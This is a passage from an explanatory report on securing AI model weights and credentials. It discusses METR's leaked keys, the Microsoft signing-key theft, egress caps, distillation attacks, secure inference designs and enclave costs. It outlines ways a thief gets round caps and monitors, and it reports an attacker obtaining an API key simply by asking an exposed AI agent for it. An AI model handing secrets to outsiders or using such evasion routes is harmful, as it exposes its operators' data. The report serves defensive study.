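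A training run has to read every shard eventually, but no single machine needs permission to read them all. If 500 machines load the data and each gets a token for one shard at a time, a stolen token gives access to 100 GB. A thief who stays on one machine for the whole run sees ten shards, or 1 TB. The program that issues the tokens can still access all 500 TB.

### METR's two incidents

Attackers tested METR's segmentation twice in 2026. METR (2026) divides its data and credentials into four categories, which it describes as a simplified version of its system:

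| Category | Data | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Transcripts and results that METR has made public | |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results and transcripts that involve only public models and information | API keys for public models |
| Sensitive model access | Results and outputs from private models, or outputs that include a model's hidden reasoning | API keys for non-public models, hidden reasoning or models without their usual safeguards |
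| Highly sensitive information | Model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents at AI companies | |

METR keeps the two more sensitive categories behind information barriers, and tries to minimise friction for researchers working with the other two.

The first incident began in March. A researcher with no access to the sensitive categories was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The server held a key to METR's general account for public models. The researcher had deliberately put the agents' control panel on the internet behind a Google login, but the panel, which was largely written by AI, had a flaw that silently disabled the login, so anyone could use the panel for several days. METR suspects that the attacker searched newly registered websites for signs of AI projects that might contain keys.

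The attacker got the API key by asking one of the agents for it, and also set up lasting access to the server. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of model credits, which the models' developer had given METR for free.

METR gives three reasons why it didn't notice sooner:

- Besides heavy traffic, its staff were used to odd error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious.
- Its usage dashboard did not show all users the requests that the model developer had refused for exceeding those limits.
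- METR wasn't paying, so it had no natural ceiling on spending, and there was no way to set a limit on this kind of key.

Relying on the bill alone is a slow way to catch misuse. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that three developers in Mexico, who normally spent about $180 a month, incurred about $82,000 in charges in two days after someone allegedly compromised their key. That is about $41,000 a day, compared with roughly $29,000 a day at METR. One of the developers argued that cloud companies should automatically halt or verify such spikes.

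Segmentation by data and role worked in METR's first incident. The attacker had full use of the stolen key for three weeks, but the key gave access only to public models, and the researcher's other access did not extend to anything more sensitive. METR and its security consultants found no compromise beyond that key.

In early May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried passwords stolen elsewhere, requested access tokens and attempted to trick staff.

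During the same period, METR accidentally exposed the faulty query function in its public transcript viewer. The function was read-only and by default covered only public data, but the bug also gave access to unpublished results. The database should have contained nothing more sensitive than results from public models, but it also held transcripts from sensitive models.

Together, the two mistakes let anyone on the internet who found the bug read sensitive transcripts without a stolen credential. Either mistake alone would have done less harm. The bug would still have exposed unpublished results about public models, while the misfiled transcripts would have been open only to people who could already read the rest of the database.

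The information barriers didn't help because they protected each transcript according to the database it was in, however sensitive the transcript was. Attribute-based encryption would have had the same weakness if the transcripts had carried the wrong label. It would be safer for the program that runs an evaluation to label each transcript according to the API key used, and for the less sensitive database to reject anything labelled sensitive. METR's list of changes doesn't include such a check.

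METR switched the query function off during its first response to the hackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. After an independent researcher reported the bug, METR took the function offline again and paid a reward. The hackers had tried the function briefly, but METR found no evidence that they discovered the bug or read any non-public data. To reach the sensitive transcripts, they would also have had to find them among the others and download them without causing an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely.

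After the first incident, METR clarified its rules about putting its credentials or data on other people's systems, began reviewing applications before researchers make them public, and added spending alerts to keys where possible. After the second, it moved its public services into an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public service can't expose internal data. It has also hired a head of security, shut down old systems, shortened credential lifetimes, narrowed permissions, and started monitoring for unusual use of API keys.

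The separate public environment is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it doesn't depend on bug-free query functions. But it protects misfiled transcripts only if they stay on the internal side. This account comes from METR itself, which showed it to some of the AI companies it works with before publication and made minor wording changes in response.

### A consumer key that opened business mail

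Two years after Storm-0558 copied the engineer's token, the group used a stolen signing key to read Microsoft customers' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board counts 22 organisations and more than 500 people as victims, including the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Microsoft had separate login systems for consumers and businesses, each with its own signing keys. The stolen key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts. The separation failed in three steps:

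1. Customers asked for a single address where their software could look up the current signing keys for both systems, and Microsoft provided one.
2. Microsoft did not adequately update the software kits that it and its partners used to check tokens, so the kits did not distinguish consumer keys from business keys.
3. Business email therefore accepted tokens signed with either kind of key.

This flaw let the key open essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service, anywhere in the world. The number of victims was small only because the group chose its targets carefully.

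The imaginary developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it gives each of its 50 compartments a separate key for signing job tokens. A thief who steals one key should be able to forge tokens only for that compartment's 10 TB, but if the storage server accepts any key's signature for any compartment, the thief can reach all 500 TB. A diagram of the compartments would look the same in both cases, so the developer has to test the separation by requesting one compartment's data with a token signed by another's key and confirming that the server refuses it.

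Microsoft had also meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it stopped replacing consumer keys that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. The responsible teams received no automatic alerts about the age of their active keys. The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023 through an alarm it had built itself. The alarm used a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers on a more expensive plan.

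The board could trace what the key gave access to, but nobody has publicly established how the group got it. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails. It later found that it had no crash dump containing the key, and corrected the statement in March 2024.

The board recommends several measures that at least one major cloud company already uses. Replacing keys automatically, perhaps every month, would have made a key from 2016 useless by 2023. Separate keys for each customer would have limited the theft to one customer's accounts, as long as the servers checked that each key matched the customer. Where possible, Google records each credential it issues in a database, so it can reject a forged token even when the signature is valid. The board notes that this doesn't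 work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins. Binding would have done little against this forgery, because someone who can sign tokens can write the fingerprint of their own key into them.

NIST has since drafted recommendations for government agencies and cloud companies in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025). In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo advises companies to protect their signing keys and destroy old ones, because forged tokens look legitimate and are much harder to detect. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, board member Joyce (2024) credits Microsoft with significant efforts to replace outdated technology and improve its basic security.

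### Do compartments slow research?

Researchers often don't know in advance which data they will need. Someone who finds an odd result in one dataset may want to look for it in ten others, and waiting for ten permissions could end the inquiry. If approval takes too long, people may get round the rules by copying data to a shared folder, lending a colleague a login or asking for broad permissions just in case. These workarounds connect compartments in ways the official list of permissions may not show, so strict rules could separate data less effectively than moderate ones.

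METR's first incident is evidence that credentials can end up outside an organisation even when its rules are fairly light. One of METR's keys was on a researcher's personal server, although METR had deliberately kept friction low for work with public models. METR doesn't say why the researcher used that server, so the incident doesn't show that friction was the cause.

Google DeepMind's approach partly answers this objection, although *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* doesn't discuss it. The paper describes a dedicated team that continuously reviews who has access to each part of the model's infrastructure and how they use it, looking for unusual activity and for access it can remove. A developer with such a team could start with fairly generous permissions and narrow them according to use. If a researcher has access to ten compartments but has opened only two in three months,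 removing the other eight cuts the data their login can directly reach from 100 TB to 20 TB and probably delays nobody. The researcher can ask for a compartment back if they need it later.

This works less well for permissions that people rarely use but need urgently, such as those for repairing a failed training run. The paper also does not report how much access the team removed or how researchers reacted. A review of official permissions would probably have missed the METR key, because the key was on a server that did not belong to METR.

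## Limits on how much data can leave

Access segmentation reduces the amount of data that a stolen credential can open. An egress limit caps the rate or volume of data leaving a protected environment. It is meant to stop a thief who has already logged in and can read the weights from copying them out.

An egress limit depends on how much data is moving, while an access control depends on who makes the request. An egress limit can therefore hold back even an administrator with every permission. A rate cap of 10 megabits per second (Mbit/s) lets out at most 108 GB a day. A volume cap might let each login send out 10 GB a day at any speed. Neither cap stops a thief from reading data on the developer's own machines.

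### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic introduced egress bandwidth controls in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections. These controls restrict the flow of data out of the secure computing environments that contain its model weights. Many of the other ASL-3 measures follow established practice at security-conscious companies, but Anthropic described the bandwidth controls as "experimental" and their first version as "preliminary".

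The controls rely on the large size of the weights, since copying them out creates a long stretch of unusual traffic that security systems can notice and block. Anthropic expects eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would find it very difficult to extract the weights unnoticed, even after breaking through most of its other defences. To set a limit, the company also had to find out what data normally left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. It sees the controls as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, in case weights eventually need them.

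The controls were still in use in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists them first among ten notable security measures and says they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. This is a more modest claim than the long-term goal of making theft very difficult. The next edition still includes the controls, according to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In that edition Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without publicly identifying which six, so the egress controls may have weaknesses that outsiders can't see.

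Neither the 2025 description nor the February one gives a rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. Keeping the rate secret is sensible, because a thief who knew what triggers an alarm could stay just below it. But the rate is itself a small secret that many people may know. All full-time employees get the unredacted version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, so a thief with one employee's login might be able to read what the public version omits.

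### What 10 megabits per second lets out

If the imaginary developer capped all its outgoing traffic at 10 Mbit/s, or 1.25 MB per second, a thief who used the whole allowance would need the following times:

| Asset | Size | Time to copy out |
|---|---|---|
| Whole training set | 500 TB | 12.7 years |
| Model weights | 2 TB | 18.5 days |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 4.6 days |
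| One shard of training data | 100 GB | 22 hours |
| Evaluation results for one model | 50 MB | 40 seconds |
| One data key | 32 bytes | 26 millionths of a second |

Whether 18.5 days is long enough depends on how quickly the developer notices the theft. If detection takes *t* seconds, the cap must be below *S*/*t* bytes per second to stop a thief from copying all *S* bytes. For 2 TB and a detection time of one day, that limit is 185 Mbit/s, which leaves a lot of room for ordinary traffic. For three weeks, the time METR's thief had, it is 8.8 Mbit/s, so a cap of 10 Mbit/s would be slightly too high.

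A company can contain misuse of a credential quickly but still be slow to detect it. When contractors misused an Anthropic API key in 2026, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But it found out from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks, as The Next Web reports. The key gave no access to weights. If it had, a thief limited to 10 Mbit/s could have taken about 7 GB in 90 minutes but 2.3 TB in three weeks.

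Compressing the weights cuts the time a thief needs to transfer them out by three quarters. The thief would have to compress them inside the protected environment, which takes computing power and might attract attention. If researchers have already made a 4-bit copy, the thief only needs to find it and can skip the compression.

No practical cap on outgoing traffic is low enough to protect evaluation results. Making 50 MB take a full day to leave would require a limit of about 580 bytes per second, at which an ordinary 2 MB web page would take nearly an hour. Training data are an intermediate case. The cap protects the whole collection very well, but a thief who knows which shard contains the licensed books can copy that shard by the next day.

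### Secrets small enough to say aloud

In their RAND report on algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that weights have a "size defense" that insights lack. Some insights fit into a few sentences, while others need a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Larger insights are harder to steal, other things being equal, but even these are quick to send over a network. At 40 bytes a line, 50,000 lines come to 2 MB, which takes 1.6 seconds to send at 10 Mbit/s.

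The researchers found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend. They give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The mechanism is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Participants in their workshop rated recruiting insiders and other non-network routes as highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. At the two highest security levels for insights, the measures also apply to AI researchers themselves and can restrict their travel and communication.

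Outsiders may be able to infer part of a model's architecture without stealing anything, by studying its answers and response times, which a commercial service has to reveal to its users.

An egress limit can therefore slow the theft of weights, which a thief could use immediately. But it does almost nothing to prevent the theft of a training method, which a rival with enough computing power, data and engineers could apply to one model after another.

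### Busy services, many exits and legitimate transfers

A cap of 10 Mbit/s is too low for a popular model. A service that sends a million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, needs 32 Mbit/s for the text alone, and formatting and network headers add to that. At 32 Mbit/s, a thief could extract the full weights in 5.8 days or the compressed copy in 35 hours. Using all of that bandwidth would interrupt the service, so a patient thief might use only 5% and extract the compressed copy in 29 days.

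The developer can limit each server separately. If 2,000 servers share the work, each sends about 500 tokens per second and needs 16 kilobits per second. Extracting the compressed copy through one server would then take nearly eight years. But a thief who controls the software that manages all the servers can send a different part of the weights through each, for a combined rate of 32 megabits per second again.

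A thief can also get around a cap on each outside connection by splitting the transfer across several of them. With 20 connections at 10 Mbit/s each, the thief can take the full weights in 22 hours. The developer needs to limit the total, which requires a shared counter for traffic through every outside connection. Leaving even one connection out of the count can defeat the limit.

A thief can also copy the weights to another site inside the boundary, such as a research cluster in a different building, because this transfer doesn't count as egress. The thief can then send the copy out from whichever site has the weakest limit. Anthropic has a separate rule that prevents anyone from writing model weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. This stops a thief from copying the weights into their own storage account with the same cloud company, but it doesn't restrict copies between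 sites inside the perimeter, where limits between compartments would help.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to move weights. If the hypothetical developer wants to send a new model to another data centre within an hour, it needs 4.4 gigabits per second, about 440 times the cap. It therefore has to make an exception, and a thief who can use that exception faces hardly any limit. The safest exception would cover one encrypted file, sent between two named sites during hours that two people have approved. Someone who diverted that transfer would get only ciphertext.

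Anthropic describes its controls as network restrictions, so they don't cover a person who carries the weights out of the building on a small drive. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 disagreed about whether such limits work, but the SL5 Standard still sets bandwidth caps.

### Answers instead of files

A developer can keep all the weights inside its own systems and send out only the model's answers, as an ordinary API does. A stolen API key is still valuable, because the thief can run up a bill and work under the customer's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Other stolen keys supply proxy services, which resell access to the models and get round Anthropic's geographic restrictions.

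Some buyers use the answers for distillation. The largest campaign Anthropic has measured involved more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. Anthropic attributes it to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and says Alibaba used the answers to train its Qwen models. These are Anthropic's own attributions, and it competes with the companies it accuses. The campaign relied mainly on fraudulent accounts, so it shows what mass querying can achieve rather than what a thief can get from one key.

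A thief who imitates a model instead of stealing its weights needs another model to train and the computing power to train it, and the result only approximates the original. Anthropic warns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that an imitation is also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A thief who wants an unrestricted model may therefore settle for an imitation.

Bandwidth caps do little against distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, offensive cyber skills or biology. At 50,000 tokens each, 10,000 transcripts would take up 2 GB, a thousandth of the size of the imaginary developer's weights, and would take 27 minutes to send at 10 Mbit/s. The developer therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as bytes.

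### Query limits and spending caps

A query limit sets how many questions a key may send in a given time. If the limit is 500 a day and a thief has the key for three weeks, the thief can collect 10,500 answers, just over Anthropic's threshold if each counts as a transcript. With a limit of 100 a day, the thief could collect only 2,100.

A daily limit on each account works for one stolen key but not for thousands of accounts. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A limit of 1,000 a day per account would barely have affected it. At that peak rate, the accounts together could collect 10,000 exchanges in about five minutes. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly switched to another.

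The developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts. One request for an expert data analysis looks harmless, but AI News describes variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to make such comparisons. The records can also reveal stolen keys. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that customer's own systems and staff, and caught several only by comparing many requests over time. Keeping this data reduces privacy, and some customers chose Anthropic's service on the understanding that it would keep nothing.

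A spending cap limits how much money a thief can spend rather than how many questions they can ask. With a cap of $50 a day and an average cost of 10 cents per exchange, a thief gets at most 500 exchanges a day. If METR had been able to set a cap of $1,000 a day on its stolen key, three weeks of misuse could have cost at most $21,000 instead of about $600,000. The cap has to be high enough for the owner's busiest days, so on quiet days the thief can use whatever the owner doesn't. A thief who reaches the cap will stop the owner's work, which is expensive but hard to overlook.

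Developers can also make each answer less useful for training. Anthropic withholds Claude's full reasoning and returns a "thinking signature", a reference that its API uses to retrieve the reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Because the reference worked like a bearer token, tying it to the original session should have prevented this. Anthropic says it is introducing new defences.

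Blocking most attempts is not enough if the attacker can keep trying. One lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful techniques in a larger campaign.

A newer defence covers the visible text a model writes between tool calls, which can reveal how it reasons. A smaller model rewrites passages of 50 to 500 tokens as shorter paraphrases. Anthropic tested its defences by training models on the resulting transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, the transcripts helped these imitator models clearly less in coding and cyber tests, but the results in biology were mixed. The defences applied only to a model called Fable 5, and Anthropic considers them "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

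Anthropic expects that closing these routes will make stealing a model's weights more attractive, because its abilities will be harder to get at through the API.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a type of data center that runs trained models and protects them from the most capable states. It aims for security level 5 (SL5), which RAND said in 2024 nobody could yet reach. The design controls which way data can move and in what form, as well as who can log in.

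Partitioning divides the facility into separate zones, which RAND calls realms, connected by data diodes that carry data in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other, so a stolen password cannot make it carry data backwards. Data crossing between zones follow formally verified protocols, which engineers have mathematically proved meet their specifications for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try.

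In a facility built on these principles, a question to the imaginary developer's model might travel as follows:

1. An outer zone checks the user's login and reduces the question to plain text of limited length.
2. A diode carries the text to an inner zone, where the weights are.
3. The model produces an answer.
4. A verified checker accepts the answer only if it has the right format and is short enough.
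5. A second diode carries the answer to the outer zone, which sends it to the user.

A thief with an outer-zone administrator's password could read questions and answers and query the model. The thief couldn't open a remote session in the inner zone or copy files from it, because the only way out is through the checker. One-way links are also awkward for engineers, because the sender never receives confirmation that a message has arrived and has to send extra data to allow for errors.

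The outgoing link remains a possible leak. If someone had planted malicious code in the inner zone before the facility opened, that code could hide pieces of the weights in answers that look normal and satisfy the format rules. A proof that the checker rejects badly formed messages wouldn't rule this out, so the rate still matters. At 1 Mbit/s, sending the compressed weights would take 46 days even if every outgoing bit carried stolen data, and hiding them in believable text would take much longer. Under RAND's approach, the whole system, down to the circuits, also has as few features as possible, which leaves fewer places for malicious code.

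RAND says that developers can build these centres now with proven technology. It also calls for detailed design and prototypes, so "proven" seems to describe the individual components rather than a complete facility. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for most commercial services, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design covers only running finished models, so the developer would have to protect the weights separately during training and transfer to the facility.

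## Costs and obstacles at frontier scale

A developer that applied all these controls everywhere would lose computing power and staff time, and could no longer use some of its hardware. A well-configured enclave slows recent NVIDIA chips very little, though slower computing is the drawback most people expect. The bigger obstacles are chips that have no enclaves, researchers who need to work directly on the weights, and rules that cut the fast links between data centres.

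### How much speed an enclave costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran language models on a single B200 server with and without enclave protection, keeping everything else the same. Protection cut the throughput of inference (running a finished model) by about 1–3% when they configured the software correctly. It cut throughput by 30–40% with standard inference software, a loss they blame on avoidable settings. Protection did not affect the GPUs' computing speed, energy use or usable memory. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, so independent replication would be valuable.

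If the imaginary developer's service needs 2,000 unprotected servers, a 2% loss means buying 41 more. A 35% loss means buying 1,077 more.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to a fixed delay each time the main processor sends the GPU an operation, and to the encryption of traffic between GPUs. The fixed delay matters less when the server handles many requests in a batch. For example, if protection adds 1 millisecond to each step, it adds 10% to a 10-millisecond step for one request, but only 2% to a 50-millisecond step for a large batch.

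*EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on an H200, an older NVIDIA chip, running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The penalty shrank as batches and inputs grew. *CloakLM* gives a higher figure of about 10–20% for enclaves in general, citing *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and a 2024 test of NVIDIA's H100. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the 10–20% is for latency, the delay a user notices, and the 1–3% is for throughput, the total work done per second.

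### Traffic between chips

Encrypted traffic can be a much larger cost in training. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) measured it on two and four protected GPUs. In data-parallel training, every GPU has a copy of the model and works through different examples. The GPUs then add up their gradients, the changes that each one's examples suggest for the weights. With *n* GPUs arranged in a ring, this works as follows:

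1. Each GPU divides its gradients into *n* pieces.
2. In *n* − 1 rounds, the GPUs pass pieces to their neighbours, who add their own. Each GPU ends up with the total for one piece.
3. In another *n* − 1 rounds, they pass the totals around until every GPU has all of them.

Each GPU therefore sends 2(*n* − 1) messages, or two with two GPUs and six with four. Each message contains only 1/*n* of the gradients, so the data each GPU sends grow by half. But every message must be encrypted and checked, and the study found that the enclave overhead tripled along with the number of messages.

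With four GPUs, the protection overhead took up 4.5% of the running time for GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, so training took about 5% longer than it would have without protection. For ResNet-101, a much smaller image-recognition model, the overhead took up 75.1% of the running time, so training took about four times as long. The difference probably depends on how much computing each model does between exchanges.

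These GPUs exchanged data over PCIe, a server's general-purpose connection. Blackwell's direct encrypted links should be much faster, but Asad and Grunseid still found that traffic over them was one of the two main sources of overhead.

Results from one server also leave out part of the problem at frontier scale. A B200 has less than 200 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them can't hold the imaginary developer's 2 TB of weights. NVIDIA's newer 72-GPU system could hold them inside one protected domain. But large training runs use many racks, and *CloakLM* points out that NVIDIA's protection does not encrypt the InfiniBand or Ethernet networks between racks, so the developer would have to add that encryption. A single machine without enclave support would also break the protection for the whole group.

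### Computing without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need for trusted hardware, because the server would compute on ciphertext and never have the decryption key. *Cachemir* (2026) applies it to language models with up to 8 billion parameters on one NVIDIA A100.

A ciphertext in this scheme consists of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,763 bits, so a full-size ciphertext takes up about 29 MB. It holds 32,768 numbers, which would normally take up 64 KB at 2 bytes each, so encryption makes the data about 440 times as large. The imaginary developer's 2 TB of weights would grow to about 880 TB.

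Each multiplication also uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity. With these settings, the server can do 13 multiplications in a row before it must refresh the ciphertext by bootstrapping, a slow procedure that itself involves 15 successive multiplications. A language model needs many refreshes for every token. *TurboFHE* (2026) spreads the work over several GPUs, but a trillion-parameter model is still 125 times the size of the largest model tested in *Cachemir*.

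Homomorphic systems for language models also usually encrypt the user's question but leave the weights readable on the server, so a thief with an administrator's password could still copy them. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that most research on private machine learning aims to protect users' data or training data. Encrypting the weights as well would make the computation even slower.

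In secure multi-party computation, several servers each hold a share of the secret numbers and compute a result together. Suppose a weight is 7, the input is 2, and calculations are modulo 11. One server holds the share 3 and the other holds 4. They multiply their shares by 2 and get 6 and 8, which add up to 14, or 3 modulo 11, the same as 7 × 2. Neither server has learned the weight. Each server can multiply its share by a known number on its own, but when both numbers are secret, or when the model applies a more complicated function, the servers have to exchange messages. A language model performs an enormous number of these operations.

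*FESC* (2026), a paper on private inference with long inputs, cites PUMA, whose paper is titled "Secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes". If PUMA takes five minutes per token, a 500-token answer takes about 42 hours. Even five minutes for a whole answer is far too slow for a commercial service, and LLaMA-7B is less than a hundredth of the size of the imaginary developer's model.

Multi-party computation is more practical for evaluation results. Three organisations that each tested a model could split their scores into shares and compute the average without revealing any individual score. This takes very little compute because it involves only a few additions.

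### SLIP: keeping back the most valuable part

Since fully encrypted computation is too slow, some researchers protect only part of the model. Refael and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, designed SLIP to let developers run models on cheap, insecure machines such as customers' laptops. A trusted machine keeps a small part of the weights, and the insecure machine holds the rest and does most of the computing.

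SLIP assumes a thief who has unlimited physical access to the insecure machine, full administrator rights on it, and knowledge of the model's architecture and of SLIP itself. The thief can also query the trusted machine but can't break into it.

To divide a layer with weight matrix *W*, SLIP writes it as a sum, *W* = *A* + *B*. The trusted machine keeps *A*, which contains most of the valuable information, and the insecure machine gets *B*. For an input *x*, the layer's output is

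*Wx* = *Ax* + *Bx*,

so each machine can compute its own part. This saves work for the trusted machine if *A* has a simple structure. Suppose *W* has 16,384 rows and columns, or 268 million weights. If *A* is the product of two thin matrices, one 16,384 by 100 and the other 100 by 16,384, the trusted machine needs only 3.3 million numbers, about 1.2% as many. Refael and colleagues suggest that the trusted machine should do no more than about a tenth of the work of running the whole model.

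The thief might be able to work out *A* by comparing the trusted machine's inputs and outputs, so SLIP masks its outputs with random numbers. Here is a simplified version with a single number, modulo 11:

1. The insecure machine's weight is 3, and the value to multiply is 4. The trusted machine has prepared the random mask 5 and knows that 3 × 5 = 15, which is 4 modulo 11.
2. It sends 4 + 5 = 9 instead of 4.
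3. The insecure machine computes 3 × 9 = 27, which is 5 modulo 11, and sends this back.
4. The trusted machine subtracts the prepared 4 and gets 1. The correct answer, 3 × 4 = 12, is also 1 modulo 11.

The insecure machine receives only the masked value, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 10. The trusted machine needs a fresh mask each time, because two values sent with the same mask would reveal their difference.

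Refael and colleagues report that the exposed part of popular language models was of little use by itself. When they tried to repair it with further training, they recovered only limited performance. Keeping more of the model on the trusted machine made repair harder.

The masking has a mathematical proof, but the claim that the exposed part is worthless depends on a hypothesis about language models and on the repair methods the researchers tried. A thief with more data or a better method might recover more. The two machines must also communicate repeatedly for every token. If a model has 100 layers and each needs one round trip of 10 milliseconds, communication adds a second per token. Inside one data centre, with round trips of 0.1 milliseconds, communication adds 10 milliseconds per token.

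This approach is attractive to a frontier developer because the trusted part might fit on a few well-protected chips. But if that part is 1% of the imaginary developer's weights, it is only 20 GB, which a thief could copy out in 4.4 hours at 10 megabits per second. The developer would lose most of the protection that the weights' size provides, and the thief might already have the other 99% from a less secure machine.

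### CloakLM: scrambling the memory layout

*CloakLM*, from researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, protects against nearly the opposite kind of thief, one outside the server's operating system, hypervisor and drivers, all of which it trusts. The thief might control a neighbouring server or another GPU on the same network, or might have attached a device to the connection between the main processor and the GPU. A thief in any of these positions may be able to copy the GPU's memory without logging in to the server that runs the model.

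Enclaves do not entirely rule this out, because NVIDIA's GPUs control access to their main memory but do not encrypt its contents. The researchers say that encrypting it would slow every memory access too much.

Ordinary software stores weights in long, orderly stretches of memory, so a thief can tell from a raw copy where each layer begins and ends. *CloakLM* makes this harder in three ways:

- It loads the layers in random order.
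- It scatters the 2 MB pages that make up each layer around the GPU's memory, and can rearrange them periodically.
- It fills the connection between the processor and the GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over it.

The researchers tested models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on NVIDIA L40S chips. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the defence reduced the share of memory in orderly stretches from 91% to 2%. The researchers could copy and rebuild 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without the defence, but not even 64 MB in that time with it. The defence also increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes.

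The researchers measured no slowdown in normal operation once the model had loaded, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 18 minutes longer to load, or less if several GPUs load their parts at once.

The security results are less convincing than the speed results. To rebuild a model, the researchers tried different orders of its memory segments until one gave the right output. A 64 MB model has 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 orders, too many to try. But each page still contains about a million readable weights. If a thief found a way to tell whether one page follows another, 32 pages would need only 992 comparisons. The researchers did not report testing this attack. They also simulated the device that taps the connection, and the model they protected from it was a small image classifier.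 With the protection, the stolen copy did no better than guessing.

*CloakLM* also does not protect against a thief who has an administrator's password for the server running the model. That thief can read the list of where each page went, which has about a million entries for 2 TB of weights. The researchers exclude this case and describe their aim as making theft harder, not keeping the weights secret.

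### Chips without enclaves

Frontier developers use chips from several makers, and most of those chips have no enclave of their own. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the blogger elsiejang1, compares the chips using public documents. The comparison appears to date from early 2026, so newer chips may differ.

| Chips | Enclave on the chip? | Other protection |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Yes, with help from an enclave on the main processor | Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs |
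| AMD Instinct | No | The main processor's enclave can extend to the GPU over an encrypted connection |
| Google TPU v7 | No | Checks on startup software; enclaves on the main processor |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | No | Isolation from Amazon's staff; attestation before the weights are decrypted |

At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative confirmed that the company's own AI chips, called TPUs, did not yet support enclaves. The comparison is based partly on whether chips encrypt their memory, which is a little misleading because NVIDIA's H100 doesn't either. The more important difference is that NVIDIA's chips can isolate a running model and prove to a KMS that they are doing so.

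Anthropic trains and runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, and OpenAI has made deals for chips from AMD and Broadcom. As elsiejang1 argues, the weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them.

Suppose the imaginary developer runs the same model at three sites. In a given year, two have a 1% chance of losing the weights and the third has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing the weights from at least one site is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9, or 11.8%. Making the two safer sites perfect would reduce it only to 10%, whereas bringing the third site down to a 1% risk would reduce it to 3%. The developer could also keep its best model off the third site, but it would then need enough protected chips elsewhere to serve all its customers.

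### Research that needs readable weights

A developer can enforce a simple rule that the weights never leave a program that only runs a model. The developer can't enforce this rule as strictly on a training program, because it changes the weights at every step and has to save checkpoints. Even if the developer encrypts the checkpoints, the program that writes them is larger and changes more often than one that only loads a finished model.

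Debugging is harder still. If training suddenly goes wrong, an engineer may need to look at the numbers in a particular layer, but enclaves are designed to disable the tools for doing this. The engineer would have to write a diagnostic program, get it approved and run it, perhaps several times, while thousands of expensive chips sit idle.

Interpretability researchers study how a model works inside, often by recording its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. These recordings can be larger than the weights. If the imaginary model has 100 layers and passes on 16,384 numbers from each, at 2 bytes per number, one token produces 3.3 MB of activations. About 610,000 tokens produce 2 TB, as much as the weights. A limit on outgoing data that stops a thief from copying the weights would also stop researchers from exporting their recordings.

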